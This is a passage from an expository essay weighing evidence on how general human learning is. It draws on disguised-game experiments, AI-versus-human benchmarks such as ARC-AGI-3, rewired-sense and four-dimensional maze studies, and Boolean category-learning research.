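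It is much harder to find something that people could never have even an accurate theory of. To show that nobody could represent it, we would apparently have to represent it ourselves, and Vlerick concludes that we cannot pinpoint a mystery. An unsolved problem is not enough, because someone may solve it later, as happened with the mechanism of heredity. A problem that Turing proved no procedure can solve is not enough either, because no computer can solve it, so the limit is not specific to humans.

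Putnam's proof comes closest to providing an example of something a human mind could not understand. If a person's predictions follow some computable procedure, there is a sequence that the person would never learn to predict by watching it. But if someone worked out the sequence and wrote down a program that generates it, the person could read the program and use it to predict every digit.

We therefore learn little from the lack of an example, since we would expect to lack one whether or not mysteries exist. Boudry and colleagues want those who believe in mysteries to show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to a solution. That is too much to ask, because nobody can survey every possible aid. For the same reason, Deutsch cannot show that people will eventually explain everything.

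More limited evidence could still favour one side. An accepted explanation of consciousness would count strongly against McGinn's view, and each supposed mystery that people solve makes the next one less convincing. But if an animal, a machine or an alien could reliably predict something that people could not, even after long study of its methods with the best available tools, that would suggest a real limit, especially if the underlying rule turned out to be short. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Wolpert sees contact with an alien intelligence, or a computer more powerful than any Turing machine, as a possible way past our limits. Chomsky thinks that ordinary experiments could also help find where human understanding ends, and researchers have already tested people on tasks as unfamiliar as mazes in four dimensions.

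## A video game stripped of what players expect

Chollet argued that people learn quickly because they already have suitable expectations, and Yudkowsky answered that only evidence could show how rigid those expectations are. Researchers can't put a human brain in an octopus, but they can change a video game until a player's expectations stop helping. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a series of disguised versions of one game.

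### One game in many disguises

The original is a simple platform game for a web browser. The player moves a figure with the arrow keys, climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching the enemy or the spikes, or falling off the lowest platform, restarts the game. The player earns a reward only by bringing the key to the door.

Dubey and colleagues changed how the game looked, or in a few cases how it handled, but kept its underlying structure, its reward and its shortest route. For each version they recruited a different group of 120 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told players to finish as fast as possible but didn't tell them what the goal was. Players had at most 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing.

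| Version | Average minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the textured empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
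| As with the plain blocks, but among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Two other changes slowed players less. Turning the screen by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

Players evidently use the pictures to work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Players took even longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks. In that version, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladders looked like fire.

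Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most general expectations matter most. Knowing that keys open doors helps, but it helps more to assume that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. They point out that infants acquire these expectations in roughly the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. (Chollet later made such early "core knowledge" a design rule for his tests.)

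This ranking is less reliable than it looks, because two of the versions combine changes. The game with decoys also hides what the objects are, which alone raised the time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, so the decoys added 3.4 minutes. The game in which no two platforms look alike also has textured empty space, which alone raised the time to 4.7 minutes, so the loss of similarity added 2.9. Counted separately, hiding what the objects are, adding decoys, texturing the empty space and removing similarity each added between 2.5 and 3.4 minutes. These add up to 11.7 minutes, but removing every cue at once added about 18. Players who lose one cue probably compensate in part by relying on the others.

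### The learning program of the day

To rule out the possibility that the disguised versions were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave similar disguises to a program that learned by trial and error and had no prior expectations. Their main game was too large for the algorithms of the time, so they used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. A standard algorithm did not come close to solving even this smaller game after 10 million steps. An algorithm that also received rewards for exploring needed about 4 million inputs to solve it.

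Hiding the objects' meaning, adding decoys or texturing the empty space made no significant difference to this program. It needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards visual similarity. The averages cover only successful runs, five of each version, but they suggest that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew.

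Forty people also played the robot game, finishing in just under a minute with about 3,000 inputs. (Holding a key down evidently counts as many inputs.) Another forty played a disguised version and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

### What the numbers allow

The version without any visual cues is the best evidence here that people are specialized. Its rules were as simple as before, but players took eleven times as long and explored almost at random. Expectations also misled players in a separate game, which contained a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

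However, players kept learning when their expectations failed, and misleading pictures delayed them by only a few minutes. They were like the learner in Yudkowsky's coin example that starts with a strong opinion and revises it, rather than the fixed rule.

The hardest version is weaker evidence for this second reading. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay to $2.25, and they do not report what share finished, so the average of 20 minutes may describe the more persistent players. Many participants also said they could solve the game only by memorizing it. Memorizing a route was enough because there was only one layout, so we can't tell whether these players had learned anything they could use in a second level.

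The robot game allows a rough estimate of how much familiar pictures help. People needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the program when the game had familiar pictures, and about 600 times fewer when it didn't. The pictures therefore account for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of 600 to explain. Some of it may come from a better way of learning and some from other knowledge, because people playing the disguised game still knew that games have goals, that arrow keys move a figure and that things fall. Dubey and colleagues also built a version that made more of this knowledge useless by reversing gravity and scrambling the keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

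All these figures measure how fast people learn, which is close to what Chollet means by skill-acquisition efficiency. LeCun's claim is about which tasks people can learn at all, and they can still learn a game that takes them twenty minutes instead of two.

### Two hours of Frostbite against 924

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) had already compared human and machine learning on Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature falls too low, while avoiding bears and other dangers. The machine was DQN, a 2015 DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen images and the score. It matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them.

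Frostbite was not one of the 29. DQN played 200 million frames of it, or about 924 hours, and still scored less than 10% of what the professional scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but they also learned slowly. After two hours, the first was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and after 231 hours it had reached 46%.

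Two of the researchers tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The professional's average was 4,335 points. One researcher scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen, and the other went from 4,060 to 6,710 in at most twenty minutes. The test was informal, and both men knew a good deal about the game's role in AI research, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

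Lake and colleagues add that a person who has learned Frostbite can immediately pursue a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a few points. They expected DQN to need retraining for each new goal.

These programs are now outdated, and Dubey and colleagues' experiment shows why the comparison favoured people. The human players already knew about ice, fish, bears and igloos, while DQN started with hardly any knowledge and had to learn to see as well as to play. The difference in hours therefore reflects preparation as well as learning.

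### A program that builds theories

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) replaced the meaningful pictures in 90 simple video games with plain coloured blocks for all players, and assigned the colours at random for each player. Some games required pushing boxes into holes, others catching butterflies or fetching a key while avoiding monsters. Each had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts, so memorizing a route would not help much. Twenty of the 300 participants played each game, knowing only which keys they could use and that they should work out the rest.

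People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions. To compare them with programs, Tsividis and colleagues calculated

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / actions needed).

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 actions scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 100,000 actions scores 0.4 × 2/100,000 = 0.000008, a score about 600 times lower. By this measure, an improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

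They also built a program of their own, called EMPA, which learns a game roughly as a scientist might:

1. It considers possible descriptions of the game, which state how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch and what counts as winning or losing.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to favour the descriptions that best explain what it has seen.
3. It tries to bring together objects that it has not yet seen touch.
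4. It uses the most probable description to simulate the future and plan a way to win.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of them. Versions without its exploration method, or without parts of its planning, failed at many games.

So a program can learn unfamiliar games about as fast as people if it begins with the right assumptions. But EMPA's assumptions fit these games unusually well, because it describes them using part of the language they are written in. That part can still describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games with ten kinds of object, but all of them have objects, collisions and countable goals. Like the standard methods that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, EMPA receives a model from its makers. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work where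 the fit is poorer, and note that people can still learn when, for example, the same collision does not always have the same effect.

The human players kept their most useful assumptions too. Objects still stood out and blocks of the same colour behaved alike, the two regularities that Dubey and colleagues rank highest. The study is good evidence that people can transfer what they learn to new layouts, but it does not show how they would do without these regularities.

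### Machines with expectations of their own

Dubey and colleagues could use a program as a neutral check because it had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. Models trained on human text and pictures do have such knowledge. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error while a vision-language model, which can interpret images, picks out the moments most worth learning from. The experimenters changed only the pictures shown to that model, for example by drawing keys as lava or covering everything in abstract patterns. The program then learned more slowly and succeeded less often, although its own view of the game had not changed. Relying on the model had given it a weakness similar to the one Dubey and colleagues found in people.

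In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on the same family of coloured-block games that Tsividis and colleagues used. The models received the positions and colours of the objects as text, and reasoned in words before each move. The 32 human players, who lay in a brain scanner, solved 75% of the levels they attempted. The best language model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, and the weakest solved 11%. EMPA solved 64% and the improved DQN 28%.

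Most of the language models needed about as many moves as people did to win a level for the first time, but people made better use of what they had found out. When winning the same level again, people typically needed 32 moves and the models needed between 45 and 88, often because the models repeated their first winning route, detours included. Larger models did this less often. The comparison is only approximate, since people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a limit on moves instead and were given some general hints about games of this type.

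### Games invented in 2026

As late as October 2025, people were clearly ahead of models on unfamiliar games. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports that 517 people outperformed five leading models in all 43 of its small interactive worlds. In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the median human score on the ten public games from Ying and colleagues' collection, where models had done so badly in February. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) achieved this in *VISTA* with a harness that keeps every image of the game and lets the model look at any of them again. They caution that the games were public before the model came out, so it may have seen them in training.

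Newly written games avoid that problem. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 text games, 49 of them private, in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, liars tell the truth when honest characters outnumber them. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt.

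A typical person might not win all 70 games. Battleday and colleagues recruited largely through academic contacts and puzzle communities, and wanted only to confirm that each game was winnable. If ten people try a game and each has a 30% chance of winning, the probability that at least one wins is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Pooled in the same way, the eight models tested on every game won 57.

Battleday and colleagues also did the opposite of the 2018 experiment, supplying knowledge instead of removing it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games on its own and 69 when given a short description of the rules and the goal, with no advice on strategy. It could evidently play nearly all of the games but usually could not work out the rules and the goal by itself. A test that explains its rules would not have revealed this difference between performing a task and learning what the task is.

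*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how ordinary players compare with models. It has 20 text games with new hidden rules that often defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not, so players' expectations mislead them, as the false pictures did in the 2018 study. Between 21 and 30 college students tried each game. Students and models played it five or ten times, and Li and colleagues scored their best result on a scale where 100 is the best possible score or an estimate of it.

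| Player | Average best score | Average gain from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the Claude Code harness | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the OpenCode harness | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini with the OpenCode harness | 34.0 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best students beat the models, but the average student scored about half as much as the strongest models and improved less with practice. The best-student results use the highest scorer on each game, picked once the scores were known, who may be a different student each time, whereas each model's score is an average over repeated trials.

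The models could write and run programs, but the students could not use code. Claude Opus 5 used programs to work out the hidden rule in a game about predicting a machine's output. Motivation may also have mattered. The two best students in that game stopped running experiments before the last round, and it is unclear whether they had no more ideas or had lost patience.

The board game Earthborne Rangers takes much longer to learn. It is published but obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives players up to ten attempts, with 21 objectives to discover, and counts the better score from their last two. In the earliest tests, models scored about the same no matter how many attempts they had. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have had higher average scores than the median of the 13 people who completed the same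 test. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two.

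## Rewired senses, four-dimensional mazes and patternless rules

Even the strangest of these games used normal vision and ordinary space, or plain sentences, and were designed so that a person could win. The dispute over human generality also concerns much less familiar tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call people "simply incapable" of adapting "at a high level" to many tasks that were not important in evolution. Researchers have tested how far human learning can go by changing what the senses receive, adding a dimension to space and using rules with no pattern.

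### An argument for specialized mechanisms

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a related claim in the early 1990s. They held that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have worked well enough to survive, for roughly these reasons:

1. Success means something different in each part of life. A mistake in choosing food has little in common with a mistake in choosing a mate, so no single standard can tell a learner what to correct.
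2. Some important facts take generations to show. The children of siblings are more often unhealthy, but nobody could learn this from experience in time to act on it. An inherited aversion works without the lesson.
3. A learner without built-in guidance has too many possibilities to try. With ten options at each of ten steps there are ten billion plans, and trying one per second would take more than 300 years.

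The third reason is a version of the point that every learner needs an inductive bias. It shows that a mind must start with some preferences, but not how many or how narrow they must be. Goldblum and colleagues found that a single preference for simplicity helps with many kinds of data. The second reason is stronger, but it mostly explains why people want certain things rather than what they can learn.

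Tooby and Cosmides agreed with the psychologist William James that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, or specialized mechanisms, just as a carpenter with more tools can build more things. So even if they are right that the mind is made of such mechanisms, the range of tasks the mechanisms can handle together is still an open question. But people should struggle to learn a task that suits none of these mechanisms.

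### Upside-down vision and pictures on the skin

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore a lens over the other that turned his view upside down. At first he reached the wrong way for everything. By the end of an eight-day trial he could move about without planning each movement. In the 1990s David Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting goggles for six to ten days, and they also soon learned to act on what they saw. But the world still looked upside down to them, and brain scans showed no change in how the early visual areas mapped it.

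In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported a device that let blind people use touch in place of sight. A television camera controlled a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in the back of a dentist's chair, so that the sitter felt a coarse picture on their skin. After some hours of practice, the six blind participants could tell shapes apart and recognize common objects. When they steered the camera themselves, they came to perceive the objects as in front of them rather than as a buzzing on their backs. But recognition was slow, and the grid's 400 points are very few compared with the million nerve fibres that leave each eye.

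Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as something that many animals do but people cannot do at a high level. The qualification "at a high level" matters because some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though much less precisely than a bat. In all these cases, people learned to use a signal that their ancestors had never received in that form, or had little use for, and they used it less well than a normal sense.

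### Ferrets that see with their hearing cortex

In a more drastic experiment, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur studied ferrets, which are born with relatively undeveloped brains. Surgery on the newborn animals had redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally carries sound to the hearing cortex.

Cells in the auditory cortex began to respond to light. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that these cells were even grouped by the slant of the lines they responded to, as cells in the visual cortex are. But this does not show whether the animal can use the signals, or whether it perceives them as sights or sounds.

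Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the researchers tested whether the ferrets saw or heard the light. They rewired only one side of the brain, and trained the ferrets to go one way when a light reached the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side alone. A ferret that took it for a sound would have gone the way it had learned for sounds, but the ferrets went the way they had learned for light.

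The rewired pathway also allowed the ferrets to tell fine stripes from coarse ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. Georgia State University, where Pallas set up her own laboratory, reports that later work showed the rewired cortex processed sound less well. According to BioProcess Online's *Ferrets Provide Information on Plasticity of the Developing Brain* (2000), Sur said that when people lose their visual cortex, other areas could take over its function "in principle, but not in practice".

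This is evidence against a strong version of the specialized-parts view, in which genes fix in advance which sense each patch of cortex can serve. It is weaker evidence about the range of tasks an animal can learn, because seeing is an ancestral task for ferrets and only the neural route was new. The ferrets also had their whole development to adjust, which an adult would not have.

The goggles, the chair and the surgery all keep neighbouring points of the image next to each other. The goggles turn the whole picture over without rearranging it, the grid of vibrators keeps the camera's arrangement, and the redirected fibres form an orderly map of the visual field in the ferret's hearing cortex. So none of these experiments tests LeCun's prediction about an infant with a scrambled optic nerve, in which neighbouring points would arrive far apart.

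### A corridor that turns in a fourth direction

Someone wearing inverting goggles only has to realign an existing sense of three-dimensional space. Realignment is not enough for an unfamiliar geometry. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano tested whether people could learn to find their way in a four-dimensional space.

Aflalo and Graziano introduced the fourth dimension with a bug that lives on a flat sheet. Four lines drawn around the bug trap it, but if we lift it slightly above the sheet, it can walk over them. Similarly, a person in a closed room could leave through a fourth dimension without touching the floor, ceiling or any wall. They called the two new directions "hot" and "cold", and coloured objects redder the further they lay towards hot and bluer the further they lay towards cold. The names and colours were only aids, since a player could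 rotate until a hot corridor lay straight ahead.

Five adults installed the game on their own computers and typically played for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each maze was a single corridor with four straight segments and three right-angle bends, one to the left or right, one up or down, and one to hot or cold. A bend to hot looked like a dead end until the player rotated correctly. At the end of the corridor, players had to point straight back to the start, which they could no longer see. The game then showed their error in degrees. Random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

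A player could beat chance by using ordinary spatial sense and ignoring one segment, so Aflalo and Graziano worked out how well that would do. Suppose all four segments have length 1. Since each runs in a different dimension, the start lies in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) from the end, if we count each segment backwards as positive. A player who leaves out the first segment points along (0, 1, 1, 1). The angle θ between the two directions is given by

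cos θ = 3 / (√4 × √3) ≈ 0.866,

so the error is 30 degrees. In the actual mazes the lengths varied, and a simulated player with perfect three-dimensional skill and no four-dimensional skill had an average error of 28 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano required players to do better than that.

| Player | Four-dimensional mazes | Total minutes in them | Average error, first ten | Average error, last ten |
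|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97° | 16° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 79° | 16° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64° | 8° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62° | 17° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 73° | 28° |

Four of the five players passed, after about 1.5 to 5.5 hours in the four-dimensional mazes. They improved unevenly. Player 1 went from chance to an average error of 46 degrees within about 20 mazes, stayed there for more than a hundred, and then improved quickly. The fifth player stopped at the level that three-dimensional skill could explain, and we cannot tell whether more practice would have helped.

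Memorizing the mazes would not have been enough, because the game drew on 100 of the 12,288 possible corridors and players rarely met the same one twice. Aflalo and Graziano conclude that the brain may navigate by general rules for handling distances and rotations, rather than by a fixed map of three-dimensional space. But they did not know what strategies their players used. A player could have counted the steps in each segment, tracked its direction after every turn, and combined the results by rule. Players were at home, so they could also have made notes. Success by these methods would be weaker evidence about the brain's sense of space, but it would still involve learning a task that no ancestor faced.

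People also vary a lot in how much they learn. In similar mazes at UC Irvine, players had to judge the direction and distance to the room where they started. All of them improved, but only two showed that they could account for every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

These experiments are hard to reconcile with the claim that people adapt only to ancestral tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that an error of 16 degrees is not high-level performance, and that a short program would make no error at all. This repeats the argument about Magnus Carlsen, and it doesn't show that people can't learn the task. A better reply is that four-dimensional space is only slightly unfamiliar. It follows the same rules of distance, rotation and perspective as ordinary space, so players could extend what they already knew.

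### A short rule and a long one

Researchers can vary how much pattern a task contains to find out what happens when there is less to extend. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the classic experiment of this kind. They used eight objects that differed in three features, each with two possible values. The objects were split into two categories of four, and people had to learn which objects belonged to which category by guessing and being corrected.

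Suppose the objects are squares or triangles, filled with solid or dotted lines, and either large or small. Here are two possible categories:

| Object | Short rule | Long rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large solid square | yes | no |
| Small solid square | yes | yes |
| Large dotted square | yes | yes |
| Small dotted square | yes | no |
| Large solid triangle | no | yes |
| Small solid triangle | no | no |
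| Large dotted triangle | no | no |
| Small dotted triangle | no | yes |

We could describe either category by listing the three features of each of its four members, 12 features in all. The short rule needs only one, "square". If we may use only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest version of the long rule is "square and (large and dotted, or small and solid), or triangle and (large and solid, or small and dotted)". That mentions 10 features, so it is hardly shorter than the list. Resemblance doesn't help either, because changing any one feature moves an object into the other category.

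There are 70 ways to divide eight objects into two such groups of four, but only six types if we ignore which feature plays which part. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994) and found the same order of difficulty. Each student learned two of the types. A student had learned a category after 32 correct answers in a row, and the averages below include those 32 answers. The table also gives two estimates of the length of each type's shortest rule, measured by the number of times the rule mentions a feature.

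| Type | Length, first estimate | Length, corrected | Average trials to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (the short rule) | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 85 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 122 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 127 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 134 |
| VI (the long rule) | 10 | 10 | more than 190 |

The first estimate comes from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, in which Feldman proposed in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a category is proportional to the length of its shortest rule. He tested this on 41 types of category with three or four features. The 215 participants saw pictures of imaginary amoebas, with the members of a "species" in the upper half of the screen and the rest in the lower half. They studied the pictures for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the amoebas from memory. They made more mistakes when the rule was longer. Rule length explained about half of the variation in difficulty,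 once Feldman also allowed for people learning a category more easily when its members are in the minority.

### Short in which language?

*A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) used a standard method for simplifying logical formulas to find shorter versions of some of Feldman's rules. With these corrections, rule length no longer predicted the order of the six types. Types II and III both had length 4, although students needed far more trials for type III.

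The choice of vocabulary causes a bigger problem. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, ask why a rule may use "and", "or" and "not" but not "one or the other, but not both". If we allow that phrase, the long rule shrinks from ten mentions to three. It is then shorter than type III, though people find it much harder. The rule is also short in plain English. An object belongs if it has an even number of the features "square", "solid" and "large", counting none as even. A rule's length therefore depends on the vocabulary chosen, which is the reference machine problem on a small scale.

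In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of the descriptions they gave were the shortest logical rule. Many people used numbers or comparisons instead. People found one category easy, though every theory predicted it would be difficult, because they noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off".

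Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think people remember separate cases and drop any feature that makes no difference. On this account, the short rule needs one case (square), type II needs two, and the long rule needs all four. The number of cases accounts for 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, slightly more than rule length does. Researchers disagree about the exact measure, but on each of these accounts, categories with fewer regularities are harder to learn.

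Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, asked how far Feldman's result would extend beyond logical categories like these. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly answered this by testing people on regular and highly irregular categories in two dimensions. The length of a category's shortest description again accounted well for people's performance.

### When only memory is left

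People can still learn something when a rule doesn't help them. Thirty-six of the 40 students who tried the long rule learned it within 400 trials. They may have noticed the even number, but with only eight objects they could also have memorized the answers.

Rote learning does not take much intelligence. In an experiment described by Tufts University, Heinemann and colleagues sorted pictures into two categories at random, so pigeons could learn them only one by one. The researchers started with 80 pictures and doubled the number whenever the pigeons' error rate fell below 15%. The set reached 640, so the pigeons must have learned 320 to that standard.

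Memorizing also quickly stops working as features are added, because every extra yes-or-no feature doubles the list. With ten features there are 1,024 answers to learn, which is feasible for people who train for memory contests. They can memorize several thousand random binary digits in half an hour. With 20 features there are more than a million answers, and hearing each of them once, at five seconds apiece, would take two months without sleep. The patternless tasks that make up most of LeCun's count of what an eye could be asked to recognize have far more answers than this.

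### An incomplete curve

These experiments suggest that people learn more and more slowly as a task retains less familiar structure. Nothing in the results suggests a sudden drop once a task goes beyond what our ancestors did. People adapt within days to an inverted view, and most of Aflalo and Graziano's players learned to navigate a four-dimensional corridor in a few hours. People learn categories more slowly as the regularities disappear, and when none remain they can only memorize. Players of the disguised video games also slowed down as they lost visual cues.

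However, this evidence isn't enough to draw the curve accurately. The groups were small, with four people wearing the goggles, six using the chair and five playing in the mazes at home. One experiment measured progress in days, another in degrees and another in trials. Only the category experiments varied the amount of pattern systematically, and they used a few features that people could easily see and name. When the features are hard to attend to separately, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour, type II becomes harder than types III to V, even though the logic of each type is unchanged.

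The largest gap is in tasks like LeCun's scrambled optic nerve, which have plenty of structure, but of a kind that may suit human learners badly. One helpful test would use pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, with every pixel moved to a randomly chosen new position and the same rearrangement used for every picture. No information would be lost, because anyone with a list of where each pixel went could restore all the pictures. That list takes about 6,400 bits, or roughly 800 characters of text.

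Participants would practise naming the digits, with corrections, and then try scrambled pictures they had not seen before. If they named only the old pictures correctly, they would have learned by rote. If they also named new ones correctly, they would have learned without one of the most useful expectations in human vision, that neighbouring points belong together. A neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer does not have this expectation built in and would learn scrambled digits as readily as normal ones, so it could be used to check that the task is learnable. A convolutional network does have it built in and should do worse.

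Researchers could also scramble the pixels only within blocks, first two by two, then four by four, and so on up to the whole picture. The information would stay the same at every step, so any slowdown would measure how much people depend on neighbouring points staying together. Participants would need weeks of practice and some way to move the digits themselves, since steering the camera helped Bach-y-Rita's participants so much. Even then, failure in adults would not prove LeCun right about infants, whose brains are still forming when the signals first arrive.

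## ARC-AGI-3: people and models in games without instructions

The experiments on unfamiliar senses, spaces and rules had no common measure of learning. In 2019 Chollet proposed skill-acquisition efficiency as a measure for both machines and people. Tests that grew out of his proposal now count how many moves people and AI models each need to learn the same unfamiliar games.

### Skill and what it cost to acquire

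Chollet discounted Deep Blue's wins because engineers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. Skill is more informative in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things instead.

His definition therefore takes four things into account besides skill:

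- The scope is Chollet's name for the task space.
- Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts.
- Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the practice examples. It is low if the simplest rule that fits the examples also handles everything that comes later.

If we leave out some weights and an average over possible courses of training, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in the scope, of

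skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the information in a solution to the task. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7, the first scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1) = 4 and the second scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1. If a third system's makers had built the whole solution into it, it would have nothing left to generalize, so the task's difficulty for that system and the system's score would both be zero.

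Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can calculate this score exactly. Unlike them, he does not average over every computable environment. He considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense and thinks a useful test should stay within the human range.

One of Chollet's examples is finding the shortest round trip through a set of points on a map. With few points, people come close to the best answer almost at a glance. When they have to find the longest trip instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Chollet also wrote that people effectively cannot navigate in four dimensions, but four of the five players in Aflalo and Graziano's mazes had already done so, at least in simple corridors.

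This view is milder than the one in his octopus essay two years earlier, where he said that general intelligence does not exist. By 2019 he was willing to use the term for human-like breadth, as long as people remembered how much it leaves out.

### From coloured grids to games

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles does not help. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle, and people need about five minutes per puzzle on average, up from about 30 seconds.

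In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, replaced the puzzles with 135 games. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as a system's ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This definition applies human-range generality to learning and adds a requirement for efficiency.

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing happens until they do. Players know which actions are available but not what the actions do, what the rules are or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

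To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning expectations that people have from birth or acquire very early. These include the following:

- Objects persist over time, move as wholes and bump into each other.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, and one thing can be inside another.
- Things fall and bounce.
- Some things act on purpose.

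The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and green does not mean "go". Players therefore can't use specific expectations, such as that keys open doors, but they can still use the general ones that helped people most in Dubey and colleagues' disguised games.

The foundation also tests whether two games are different enough by checking whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably share too much. This is a practical version of the idea that two things have something in common if describing them together takes less space than describing them separately.

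### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. The study behind this figure, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. (The technical report gives 486 participants across 414 candidate games.) Each person had one attempt at each game. Participants received about $130 for the session and $5 for every game they completed, and were not told that the study was related to AI.

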